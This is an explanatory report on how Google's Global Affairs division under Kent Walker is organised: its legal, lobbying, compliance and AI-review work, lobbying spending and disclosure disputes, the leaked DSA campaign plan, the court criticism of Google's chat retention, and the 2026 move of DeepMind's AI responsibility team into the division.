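# Google's Global Affairs division under Kent Walker: how Alphabet's policy arm is built and what it does

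## How Google's legal and policy work came under one executive

Global Affairs is the division that handles legal and government matters for Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Its lawyers defend Google in court, and its lobbyists argue the company's case to legislatures and regulators. Other teams write the rules for what people may post on Google's services and check that the company obeys the law. Since September 2026 it has also included most of Google's AI responsibility staff, who test models for serious risks. Kent Walker, a former federal prosecutor, has run it since June 2018, when "Global Affairs" was added to his title.

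A chief legal officer is responsible for all of a company's legal work. The officer's lawyers fight lawsuits, usually with help from outside firms, review contracts and acquisitions, hand over documents to investigators, and tell engineers when a planned product would break a law. A government affairs team, which Karan Bhatia leads at Google, works on laws while they are still drafts. Its members meet legislators and officials, file comments on proposed rules, and seek terms the company can accept. A content policy team writes the company's own rules, such as which videos YouTube removes and which advertisements Google refuses. Its work often overlaps with that of the other two teams, because some governments demand that Google take material down while others accuse it of taking down too much.

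### From general counsel to Global Affairs

The most reliable record of who held which job is the proxy statement, which a US public company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting and which includes short biographies of its top executives. Press accounts can be off by years. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026), for instance, credits Walker with five years of handling global affairs. That matches his time in his present title, but counting from his first title that included the words "global affairs" gives nearly eight years.

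Walker joined Google in November 2006 as vice president and general counsel, according to Alphabet's *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021). He had been an assistant US attorney in San Francisco and Washington and then an executive at Netscape, AOL and eBay. Although the general counsel is the top lawyer at many companies, Walker ranked below David Drummond, who had been Google's general counsel from 2002 and became chief legal officer in December 2006, a month after Walker arrived (Alphabet, 2020). Walker became a senior vice president in December 2010 and remained general counsel.

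Drummond was also head of corporate development, the team that buys and invests in other companies. Axios' *David Drummond is out at Alphabet* (2020) describes a remit running from legal and regulatory strategy to investments. So one executive oversaw both Google's lawsuits and its approach to regulators well before Global Affairs existed. Walker's division later added the lobbying staff and the content rules, but it did not include deal-making.

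For years, Google kept public policy with communications rather than legal, so one executive dealt with both the press and politicians. Rachel Whetstone held that job until she left for Uber in 2015. Google then split the two functions, and in 2016 Caroline Atkinson, a former adviser to President Obama, took over public policy. Bhatia succeeded her in June 2018, the same month Walker became Senior Vice President, Global Affairs, and Chief Legal Officer of Google.

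It is unclear exactly when the policy staff began reporting to Walker. Alphabet's 2020 proxy has no biography of him, and the 2021 proxy lists government affairs among his teams without giving a date or a reason. His June 2018 title is the first clear evidence of the change in the filings, but the transfer may have happened earlier.

The reason is even less clear. In February 2019 Bhatia reorganized Google's worldwide lobbying operation and told staff in an email, which Axios' *Scoop* (2019) published in part, that "heightened public focus on tech" and the growth of the business were placing greater demands on the company. That explains why Google wanted a stronger policy operation, but not why a lawyer should run it. A plausible inference is that Google's worst political problems had by then become legal cases, which made it hard to separate lobbying from legal defence. The European Commission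 fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 over its shopping search results and €4.3 billion in July 2018 over its Android phone software.

Drummond had moved to Alphabet when Google created its parent company in October 2015. On January 10, 2020, Alphabet (2020) announced that he would retire at the end of the month. The board was then investigating sexual misconduct at the company, including Drummond's workplace relationships and his handling of complaints against other executives, including former Android chief Andy Rubin. He received no exit package, and Alphabet named no replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alphabet's legal chief to retire after misconduct allegations* (2020).

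Walker took over the job in stages. In January 2020 he became Alphabet's corporate secretary, the officer who keeps the board's formal records and handles its notices to shareholders. But the 2021 proxy still lists him as chief legal officer of Google only, and lists none for Alphabet. In November 2021 he became President, Global Affairs, and Chief Legal Officer of both companies, according to Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022). Alphabet raised his base salary and those of three other senior executives from $650,000 to $1 million, effective January 2022.

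He holds the same titles, along with that of secretary, in the company's latest proxy statement, which Alphabet (2026) filed in April 2026. He is one of five executive officers, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Bloomberg Government, his 2024 pay of $30.2 million made him the best-paid lawyer in the S&P 500. He received $29 million for 2025.

### What Walker's mandate has covered

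Walker's biography in each Alphabet proxy statement has one sentence on the teams he oversees, which the company has rewritten at least twice since 2021. The 2021 version included "responsible innovation", Google's name at the time for reviewing its own AI projects. Alphabet had dropped it by the *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) and had added AI back under another name by 2026.

| Proxy statement | Teams under Walker | Internal council |
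|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2021 | Content policy, government affairs, legal matters, philanthropy, responsible innovation | Chairs the Advanced Technology Review Council |
| Alphabet, 2022 | Same as 2021 | Same as 2021 |
| Alphabet, 2023 | Content policy, government affairs, legal and compliance matters, philanthropy | Same as 2021 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Content policy and responsible AI development, government and regulatory affairs, legal, risk and compliance matters | Co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council |

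Walker kept the AI reviewers, although the 2023 wording suggests otherwise when read alone. Early in 2024 the Responsible Innovation team was still part of Global Affairs, inside its office of compliance and integrity, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. "Compliance" entered the biography in the same year that "responsible innovation" dropped out, most likely because Alphabet had come to treat responsible innovation as a branch of compliance. If so, that is a real change in outlook even if the team stayed where it was, because a compliance office checks whether a project breaks a rule, whereas the Responsible Innovation team had been set up to ask whether Google ought to do the project at all.

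AI returns in the 2026 biography with the phrase "responsible AI development." Alphabet filed the biography in April, so the phrase must refer to people Walker already had. They are most likely the responsibility teams that Google put into its central Trust and Safety group in 2024, a step it announced in *Building for our AI future*. The roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, did not transfer until September, as DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

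Philanthropy is the only item permanently dropped from the list, at some point between the 2023 and 2026 filings. The 2026 biography doesn't explain why or identify who took it over. The remaining teams have more in common, since they all deal with rules, whether a government's or Google's own.

"Risk" is new in 2026 and has at least a parallel at board level. In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee of three independent directors, which took over compliance from the audit committee. Its duties include evaluating the company's positions on "legislation, regulation, enforcement, litigation, and social or political issues", so one committee now reviews both lobbying and lawsuits, much as Walker manages both.

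These sentences give no headcounts or budgets, so they don't show how large each team is. They also vary with the audience. Google's *Kent Walker*, written for readers of its blog, describes him as overseeing "the company's engagement with governments around the world" but doesn't mention that he runs the legal department.

### One position in court and before regulators

The practical reason to combine legal and policy work is consistency. Suppose a company's lawyers tell a judge that its search engine faces fierce competition, while its lobbyists tell a parliament that no rival could match it. Opposing counsel can quote the second statement in court. A promise made to settle a lawsuit can also later become the model for a new law. An executive who oversees both kinds of work can catch such conflicts early and decide whether the lawsuit or the legislation matters more.

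In November 2024, after the US Justice Department proposed remedies in its search monopoly case against Google, Walker published a post titled "DOJ's staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America's global technological leadership", which Google filed under public policy. In it, he responded to the proposal for Google as a litigant and appealed to politicians who care about American technology. The post needed only one person's approval. Bloomberg Government places Walker in a growing group of corporate general counsels with hybrid roles.

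The objection is that some jobs in Global Affairs are meant to restrain the company and others to win arguments for it. A compliance lawyer who finds a violation has to report it upward. If the executive at the top of that chain is also responsible for persuading regulators that no violation exists, that executive has an additional reason not to want the finding. DIGITIMES reported a similar concern among employees about the 2026 transfer, that moving the AI team closer to lobbying could reduce its independence and its ability to identify risks in new models.

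In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover business or lobbying advice merely because a lawyer gave it. When the same executive gives both legal and non-legal advice, the company can more easily claim the privilege too widely, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

Critics who doubt that Walker's department can police the company usually start with a memo from 2008, when Google was under antitrust scrutiny over a planned advertising deal with Yahoo. In it, Walker urged employees to "communicate with care" by thinking twice before writing to one another about sensitive subjects and by avoiding speculation and sarcasm, because a regulator or an opponent in court might read the messages. Most corporate lawyers have given some form of this advice. The trouble came from Google's decision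 to make "off the record" the default setting for internal chats, which meant that the system deleted them after a day.

US law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to keep the records that bear on it. Google left employees to decide for themselves which chats to save, and three federal judges later criticized the results:

- In March 2023 James Donato, who was hearing the litigation over Google's Play app store, found that the company had failed to preserve relevant chats and had intended to subvert the exchange of evidence. At the trial that followed, he allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google.
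- Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions, and added that nobody should take this as approval.
- Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025. She also declined to impose a penalty, having found enough evidence without the chats, but wrote that the company's disregard of the evidence rules and its misuse of attorney-client privilege might well deserve one.

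Google has said that it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously, that it has produced millions of them, and that the Justice Department had known about its chat settings for years. In 2023 it changed the system to automatically save the chats of employees under a preservation order. In 2024 the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, and two other groups asked the State Bar of California to investigate Walker personally, alleging that he had coached the company to destroy records.

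The dates make this episode weaker evidence against the combined role than critics sometimes suggest. The memo came ten years before the Global Affairs title, when Walker was general counsel under Drummond and public policy sat with communications. The chat policy came from an ordinary legal department with no lobbyists in it. The episode is better evidence of how Walker's lawyers behaved when a duty to the courts conflicted with the company's interest in winning. Two of the three judges thought the conduct serious but imposed no penalty, and none of the three thought the department had got the balance right. Walker now also oversees compliance, risk and AI testing.

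Well before those rulings, some Google employees had come to see Walker as someone who restricted information. In November 2019 he argued in an internal newsletter that the company had outgrown its practice of letting workers open nearly any internal document. TechCentral's *Inside the culture war tearing at Google* (2019) called the reaction a firestorm, and Fortune (2019) reported that employees protested with a flood of automated notifications. A Google spokeswoman replied that the company had to protect user and business information and was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns or debate its activities.

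## How the government affairs team is organised, directed and paid for

In June 2018, Bhatia took over the team now called Government Affairs and Public Policy, which had about 250 people, according to The Information. The team had lacked a permanent leader since Atkinson stepped down the previous year. After he left, 9to5Google's *After nine months without, Google hires new Global Head of Policy* recounts, Google announced that it would run the team from its Mountain View headquarters instead of Washington, under Walker. Walker therefore oversaw the lobbyists before his title included "Global Affairs".

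The team had grown region by region as Google expanded, and the regions had little to do with one another. Reuters' *Google policy head retools team for global lobbying push* (2019) reported that when governments in several parts of the world raised the same concern, each regional office started its own project to write a proposal on it.

The complaint in Washington was instead that Google's top executives rarely turned up. When the Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on election integrity in September 2018, Google offered Walker as a witness. The senators wanted Pichai or Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, and left an empty chair for Google. Google's Washington leadership eventually recognized this as a blunder. The episode, together with defeats over copyright in Europe and censorship in Asia, gave Bhatia wide freedom to make changes.

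### The 2019 redesign

Bhatia came from General Electric, where he had overseen more than 100 government affairs staff in 35 countries, according to Axios' *Google hires GE's Karan Bhatia as Global Head of Policy* (2018). At Google he separated writing policy from delivering it. Central "centres of excellence" under Leslie Miller, each covering one issue such as data privacy or competition law, wrote the company's positions. The regional teams spent more of their time meeting legislators and regulators. Another group, under Wilson White, told YouTube, Google Cloud and the other businesses what the policy staff learned.

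Under this design, Google should make the same arguments about a privacy bill in Brazil as about one in India. The regional staff adapt and deliver those arguments, while White's group warns the product teams that would have to comply with either bill.

Bhatia also added "government affairs" before "public policy" in the unit's name. In a February 2019 email to staff, reported by Axios, he said the new name reflected a greater focus on "the government stakeholders critical to Google's operations". The people who spoke to Reuters described the change as prioritising building relationships over writing white papers.

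Building relationships with politicians requires senior executives, but Pichai had been reluctant to make meeting politicians one of his main duties. After Bhatia arrived, Pichai travelled to Washington every quarter and met President Trump on one of those trips. Bhatia also considered having individual businesses hire their own lobbying firms, which would have given their leaders a reason to take part.

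The structure seems to have lasted. In March 2026 Google advertised for a Cloud policy manager in Bhatia's team (Google, 2026). In June it listed a Brussels job for one product line, *Government Affairs and Public Policy Manager, Platforms and Devices* (Google, 2026). The team is also much bigger, with 450 people in more than 50 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's page *Karan Bhatia*.

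### The four regions and their heads

| Region | Head in June 2019 | Latest known head |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | Not yet named | John Connell, from January 2026 |
| Europe | Not yet named | Annette Kroeber-Riel, in post in 2024 |
| Asia Pacific | Ted Osius | Wilson White, in post in 2025 |
| Emerging markets | Doron Avni | Doron Avni, from an undated biography |

Google has repeatedly chosen a Republican as its top lobbyist in Washington. Susan Molinari, a former member of Congress, held the job until late 2018. Mark Isakowitz, who took over in 2019, had been chief of staff to Senator Rob Portman. Portman had recently dealt the industry a serious defeat with a law making websites liable for content that enables sex trafficking, according to Politico's *GOP staffer tasked with saving Google from trouble in D.C* (2019). Republicans were then accusing Google of suppressing conservative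 speech, so a well-connected Republican had obvious appeal. Isakowitz returned to the Senate in 2025 as another senator's chief of staff. His successor, Connell, had been chief of staff to Senator Todd Young, a leading Republican on AI, according to Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role*.

The other regions have drawn more on diplomats and Google's own staff. Osius is a former US ambassador. Michaela Browning, who ran Asia Pacific between Osius and White, had spent more than 27 years as an Australian diplomat, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Michaela Browning*. Kroeber-Riel joined Google in 2007 and built its policy team in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Annette Kroeber-Riel*.

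The regional and product roles overlap in White's present job. He runs government affairs for Asia Pacific from Singapore and also leads the global policy teams for Android, Chrome and Pixel, according to *Wilson White*, a speaker biography from the anti-scam alliance GASA.

The emerging markets group covers most of the remaining regions. The World Governments Summit's *Doron Avni* lists Avni's territory as Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Russia. Google's 2025 job listing, *Emerging Markets Manager, Government Affairs and Public Policy*, adds the Caucasus, Central Asia and Turkey, although the job is based in Washington.

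Google DeepMind has its own policy staff, but it is unclear whether they report to Bhatia or to DeepMind's management. Google's public account of who directs its lobbying covers only Bhatia's team.

### Who checks the lobbyists

That account is Google's *Transparency*, a page on the company's political activity last updated in February 2026. Bhatia oversees US lobbying and works directly with Walker, who reports to the chief executive. Google's Risk, Compliance, and Integrity team runs the approval process for lobbying and political donations and makes sure the company discloses them as the law requires. The board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, reviews the lobbying once a year.

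The compliance team, like the lobbyists, reports to Walker. It can stop an illegal donation or correct a faulty filing, but it is not responsible for judging whether a lawful campaign is wise.

The board committee is outside Walker's chain of command and has a broader brief, covering lobbying, corporate political spending and NetPAC. But its yearly review comes too late to stop most campaigns. Bhatia is also a principal adviser to the board on policy, according to his World Economic Forum biography, so the directors get at least some of their advice from the person whose work they are reviewing. Google's page also omits how the committee shares the work with the board's newer Risk and Compliance Committee.

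### NetPAC, state elections and trade associations

US law bars companies from giving their own money to federal candidates but lets them set up a political action committee, a fund that collects personal donations from employees and passes them to candidates. Google created NetPAC, its committee, in 2006. A bipartisan board of employees chooses the recipients, chiefly by their policy positions. It also considers whether they hold leadership posts in Congress, sit on committees that matter to Google or represent places where the company has staff. In 2025 NetPAC began giving to some state candidates too.

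In the many states that allow corporate donations, Google gives its own money directly. A government affairs vice president oversees these donations, and the compliance team reviews them. Google publishes a list of the donations every quarter.

Google also states that it has never used corporate money for "independent expenditures", which are campaign spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate. A company that gives to an outside spending group can truthfully say that it made no independent expenditure, because the group did the spending. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to such groups in the 2026 elections for California's legislature. That share is for the whole industry, and Google's part of it may be much smaller.

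Under a separate rule, Google forbids trade associations and other tax-exempt groups to use its dues for political expenditures. It sends a letter saying so with every payment and reserves the right to cut off a group that breaks the rule. But money is interchangeable, so an association can spend Google's dues on rent and another member's dues on political campaigns.

The ban also leaves associations free to lobby, and Google says it respects their right to set their own agendas. These associations spend much less on federal lobbying than Google does. Google is a member of TechNet and NetChoice, which spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

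### What Google spends on lobbying

Google hired its first Washington lobbyists in 2003. In 2011, days after news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company for monopoly, it hired 12 more lobbying firms. By 2018 it was spending $21.2 million a year on lobbying, more than any other US corporation.

Bhatia then cut back on outside lobbying firms. Reuters reported that Google had used 26 of them in the United States in 2018 and had threatened to drop as many as 20. In June 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google had dismissed six, which together accounted for about half of a $20 million domestic budget.

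Public filings cast doubt on that last figure. The 12 firms Google dropped had earned only $1.8 million between them in 2018, according to *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, an August 2025 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies. The filings are the better evidence for lobbying fees, although firms need not report consulting that falls outside the legal definition of lobbying.

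Google's reported lobbying spending fell by 65% in two years, to $7.5 million in 2020. The Tech Transparency Project attributes much of the drop to Google's decision in early 2020 to move its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. A company must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act if it has an employee who spends at least 20% of their time lobbying. Once registered, it must also report the cost of any lobbying by its executives, including a share of their pay. After the move, nobody left in the main company reached the 20% threshold, so Google reasoned that it no longer had to register and stopped reporting its executives' lobbying.

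Google called this "a technical change that aligns with how other companies report". William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, called it a "shell game" that the act doesn't permit. He thinks the subsidiary lobbies for Google rather than for itself, so its reports should cover both.

The disclosure gap is real, but it can't account for most of the fall. Google's yearly total fell by $13.7 million between 2018 and 2020, and $9.4 million of that drop came in 2019, before the subsidiary existed. Spending had already fallen to $3.36 million in the first quarter of 2019, from an average of $5.3 million a quarter in 2018, and Google had not yet dismissed the firms. Google attributes the fall to the restructuring of the team and the pandemic, but only the restructuring could have affected spending that early.

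The size of the gap is also hard to judge. The Tech Transparency Project calculated that one week of lobbying by Pichai in 2022 would have added at least $4.3 million to the reports. But his pay that year, nearly $226 million, included a stock award that Alphabet grants only every three years, so the same week in a year without the award would have added far less.

Spending has since recovered, according to figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the data firm Quiver Quantitative and Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

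| Period | Reported federal lobbying | Company counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $21.2 million | Google | Tech Transparency Project |
| 2019 | $11.8 million | Google | Tech Transparency Project |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | Google | Tech Transparency Project |
| 2024 | $12.3 million | Google | Tech Transparency Project |
| July–September 2025 | $3.6 million | Google | Axios |
| October–December 2025 | $3.35 million | Google Client Services | Quiver Quantitative |
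| January–March 2026 | $2.86 million | Google Client Services | Quiver Quantitative |
| April–June 2026 | $5.3 million | Alphabet | Issue One |

One of the last two rows covers a subsidiary and the other covers the whole group, so they do not show that spending nearly doubled in one quarter. Even so, $5.3 million equals Google's average quarterly spending in its record year. Meta spent more, and it led again in the third quarter of 2026 with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

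Contract lobbyists also remain important. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, against Meta's 86. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter, which Connell signed, lists the same seven in-house lobbyists throughout, so most of the 111 must work for outside firms or other Alphabet companies.

In the European Union, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public register. Google's declared budget in 2021 was about €5.75 million, the largest of any technology company and slightly more than Facebook's and Microsoft's.

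### The leaked plan against the Digital Services Act

In 2020 the European Commission was drafting the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content, and a companion law, the Digital Markets Act, which addresses the market power of the largest platforms. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was one of the two officials in charge. That October the press obtained an internal Google presentation titled "DSA 60-day plan update".

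Google's overall aims were to remove "unreasonable constraints" on its business and to "reset the narrative" about the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Silicon UK. It planned to "undermine the idea DSA has no cost to Europeans" and argue that the law limited the internet just as people needed it most, during the pandemic, as Espinoza (2020) reported in the Financial Times. It also planned to "increase pushback" on Breton, get American allies to push back against him too, erode support for the law inside the Commission and have "academic allies" raise questions about the rules.

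If Google was following the 2019 design, the central staff wrote the arguments and the Brussels team took them to officials and possible partners. The American part of the plan would have needed help from Washington. The old regional offices, with their separate proposals, would have had difficulty running such a campaign.

The centrally prepared plan named the Dutch travel site Booking.com as a possible ally, but Booking.com told the Financial Times that it had no intention of cooperating with Google and that their interests were "diametrically opposed."

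The presentation also carried the watermark "privileged and need-to-know", although the aims the press published were those of a lobbying campaign, not legal advice. A lawyer may still have advised on parts of it.

Breton showed Pichai the document on a November video call that Google had requested before the leak. "I'm not naive," Breton told journalists the next day, adding that he had found the tactics "a bit old fashioned", according to Reuters' *Google CEO apologises for document*. Pichai apologised and said he had neither seen nor approved the plan. A person familiar with the call told Reuters that the apology was for the way the document came out, but Pichai also told Breton that such tactics were "not the way we operate", Silicon UK reported. If Pichai's account is right, a campaign against a named European commissioner went ahead without approval from the chief executive, who is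 at the top of the management chain that runs through Bhatia and Walker.

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites the plan in *Innovation or irrelevance* as open proof of a wider method, in which technology companies fund think tanks and associations that then repeat their message. Much of the plan is still standard lobbying. *Platform lobbying*, an academic study of the DSA negotiations, lists coalition building and public relations among five common strategies of corporate influence. Targeting one official and using allies whose link to Google the public might not see were harder to defend.

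At a Canadian parliamentary committee hearing, a member of parliament later described the leaked plan to Walker and asked whether such practices were usual for Google. According to the record at openparliament.ca, the member said the plan included an attempt to "seed a trade dispute" between the United States and Europe.

The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Google's American lobbyists still work on both laws. The company's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 lists "DMA/DSA" as a trade issue they raised with Congress, alongside tariffs on China. US law requires Google to name the subjects it lobbies on, but not to disclose what it asked for.

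## How Global Affairs came to write and apply Google's own AI rules

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google published its first company-wide AI rules after employees protested against a military contract. Google was supplying AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. According to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on June 7, Pichai announced the AI Principles. Walker had overseen their drafting.

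The protest probably sped up the rules more than it created them. Google had started work on an ethical charter for AI in 2017, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* describes a patchwork of internal policies that went back years. Maven's influence is clearest in the list of things Google promised not to build.

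That list came after seven objectives. Google said AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and go only to uses that fit the principles. It then ruled out four kinds of AI:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone injure them;
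- surveillance that goes against accepted international norms;
- anything meant to breach well-established principles of international law or human rights.

The first item let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so only the other three were real prohibitions. Even those left a lot to judgement. Software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody, but it may help someone choose a target, so a competent lawyer could have argued that Maven was either permitted or banned. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

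### How a review worked

Google gave most of the work of deciding borderline cases to a new Responsible Innovation team in Walker's division. The team started in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees. By December of that year Google had completed more than 100 reviews, Walker wrote in a post covered by VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Three core groups ran the process, but Google did not publicly name their leaders, 9to5Google noted.

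A review could begin when a product team asked for advice or when the reviewers picked a project from a running list of new research papers and product ideas. The reviewers identified which principles the project touched, estimated how large its benefits and harms might be, and consulted the company's specialists in privacy, security and fairness. They also looked at Google's decisions in earlier cases, which Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law.

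The reviewers then decided whether Google should pursue the project. They could ask for changes first, such as a test for bias. If the decision might affect several products, the case went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, the committee of senior executives that Walker chaired. The council's ruling could become a precedent for later reviews.

The best-documented case is facial recognition. In 2018 reviewers at Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other organisations, proposed not offering a general-purpose facial recognition service, which customers could have built into almost any software, including tools for tracking people. The council agreed and told the team to look for narrower products. Walker announced the decision on December 13, in a post mostly about helpful uses of AI in Asia. He wrote that "unlike some other companies", Google Cloud would not offer such a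 service until it had worked through the technology and policy questions, as Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google closer to Microsoft's position than to Amazon's.

The ruling served as a precedent. After several years of consultation, Google Cloud returned to the council with a tightly restricted service for recognising celebrities, and the council approved it. BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, assessed the service's effects on human rights.

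Lower-level committees decided other cases. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee rejected products that would assess people's creditworthiness, because it concluded that, with the data and methods then available, the products could treat people differently by race or gender. A second committee, of four senior executives who all had to agree, later refused many custom deals of the same kind. Google Cloud then paused all such custom work.

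Google gave up potential sales by refusing these projects, which is decent evidence that the reviews had some effect. But nearly all of the evidence comes from Google, which chose the examples. It published the number of reviews but not how many ended in a refusal, so the same few examples could have come from a process that approved nearly every project.

The council's most consequential ruling may have been its 2021 decision on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It allowed cautious research but said that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the principles. At the time, Walker chaired the council, which had the final say on Google's most important future product.

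### The outside council

All of these reviewers worked for Google. Walker tried to add outsiders on March 26, 2019, by announcing an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year, discuss hard cases such as facial recognition and publish a summary. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

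Johnson and Lichfield report in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on immigration, LGBTQ people and the environment. Google neither removed nor defended her. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, it abolished it, saying the group "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

The council's end probably mattered less than the fuss suggests. Google had presented it as a step towards accountability, as The Verge noted, but Google picked all the members, and their role was to offer perspectives. Walker's announcement gave them no power to stop a product or to see one before launch. Google's reviewers could still consult outsiders case by case, as they did with BSR, but Google decided when to ask and what to ask about.

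### How the reviewers were scattered

The internal system kept growing for a while. By 2021, more than 19,000 employees had taken a course on the principles. Google's *AI Principles 2022 Progress Update* (2022) defended the approach partly by arguing that finding a problem early saves engineers from rebuilding a product after launch.

In early 2024, the Responsible Innovation team lost its leader and Google broke it up. WIRED first reported the change, and OODA Loop relayed its account. About 90% of the team's roughly 30 people went to Trust and Safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

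They still worked under Walker after the move, since his responsibilities also included trust and safety, according to his biography in CFR's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The questions they asked probably changed, because Trust and Safety mostly deals with how people might misuse a product that Google has already decided to offer. Their old team had already been left out of the biggest case, because a separate council inside Google DeepMind reviewed Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

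A few months later, Google moved another set of responsibility teams from its research division to DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In September 2026 it moved a DeepMind team the other way.

| Date | Staff | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team | Compliance office, Global Affairs | Trust and Safety, Global Affairs |
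| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs |

It is unclear how many people made both of the last two moves.

### The 2025 rewrite

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post explaining why. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

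Competition explains why Google might want military customers, but not why a ban on illegal surveillance had become a handicap. It seems more likely that Google no longer wanted to rule out any category of work in advance. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, instead sets out methods for mapping, measuring and managing risks. Google can still refuse a contract under that approach, but employees can no longer point to a published rule that the contract breaks.

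In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Gemini and is open to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google supplied it with AI agents for unclassified work. Quartz reported that DeepMind staff had heard at an internal meeting in January that more such agreements were coming. A further deal with the Pentagon led some DeepMind scientists to protest.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who fought that deal from inside and then left, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's principles "haven't changed". The published text has changed since 2018, so the claim is wrong if Hassabis was referring to the text. He may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms as it always did, which is easier to defend but would not have reassured people who had relied on the list.

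### The 2026 transfer and the dispute over it

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into Global Affairs. Drecksler (2026) writes in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move.

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such tests check whether a model would give someone making such a weapon real help beyond what they could easily find elsewhere. The team also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES reported that some members worry about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models after the move.

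Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them less view of what Gemini's developers were doing, making it harder to know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

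Public reporting on the team appears to have mostly stopped after the move, so there is little evidence yet for or against either prediction. But Google has disclosed enough about how it releases models to test parts of both.

This team probably can't delay a release, and probably couldn't before the transfer either. In its latest responsibility report, Google (2026) describes expert reviews before each launch, and a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves model releases. If that is still the arrangement, the people who find a danger now work in a different division from those who can act on it. In 2021 the opposite problem was more likely, because Walker's council ruled on language models while the researchers building them worked elsewhere.

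Staying in DeepMind would not have made the team independent, though. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind, with responsibility for developing Gemini and for its consumer app. Pichai told staff in the announcement that "we have to continue to move fast" (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Four sources in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026) blamed Google's bureaucracy for slower releases than its rivals managed. An executive under that pressure is likely to see a safety tester's request for another month as more bureaucracy.

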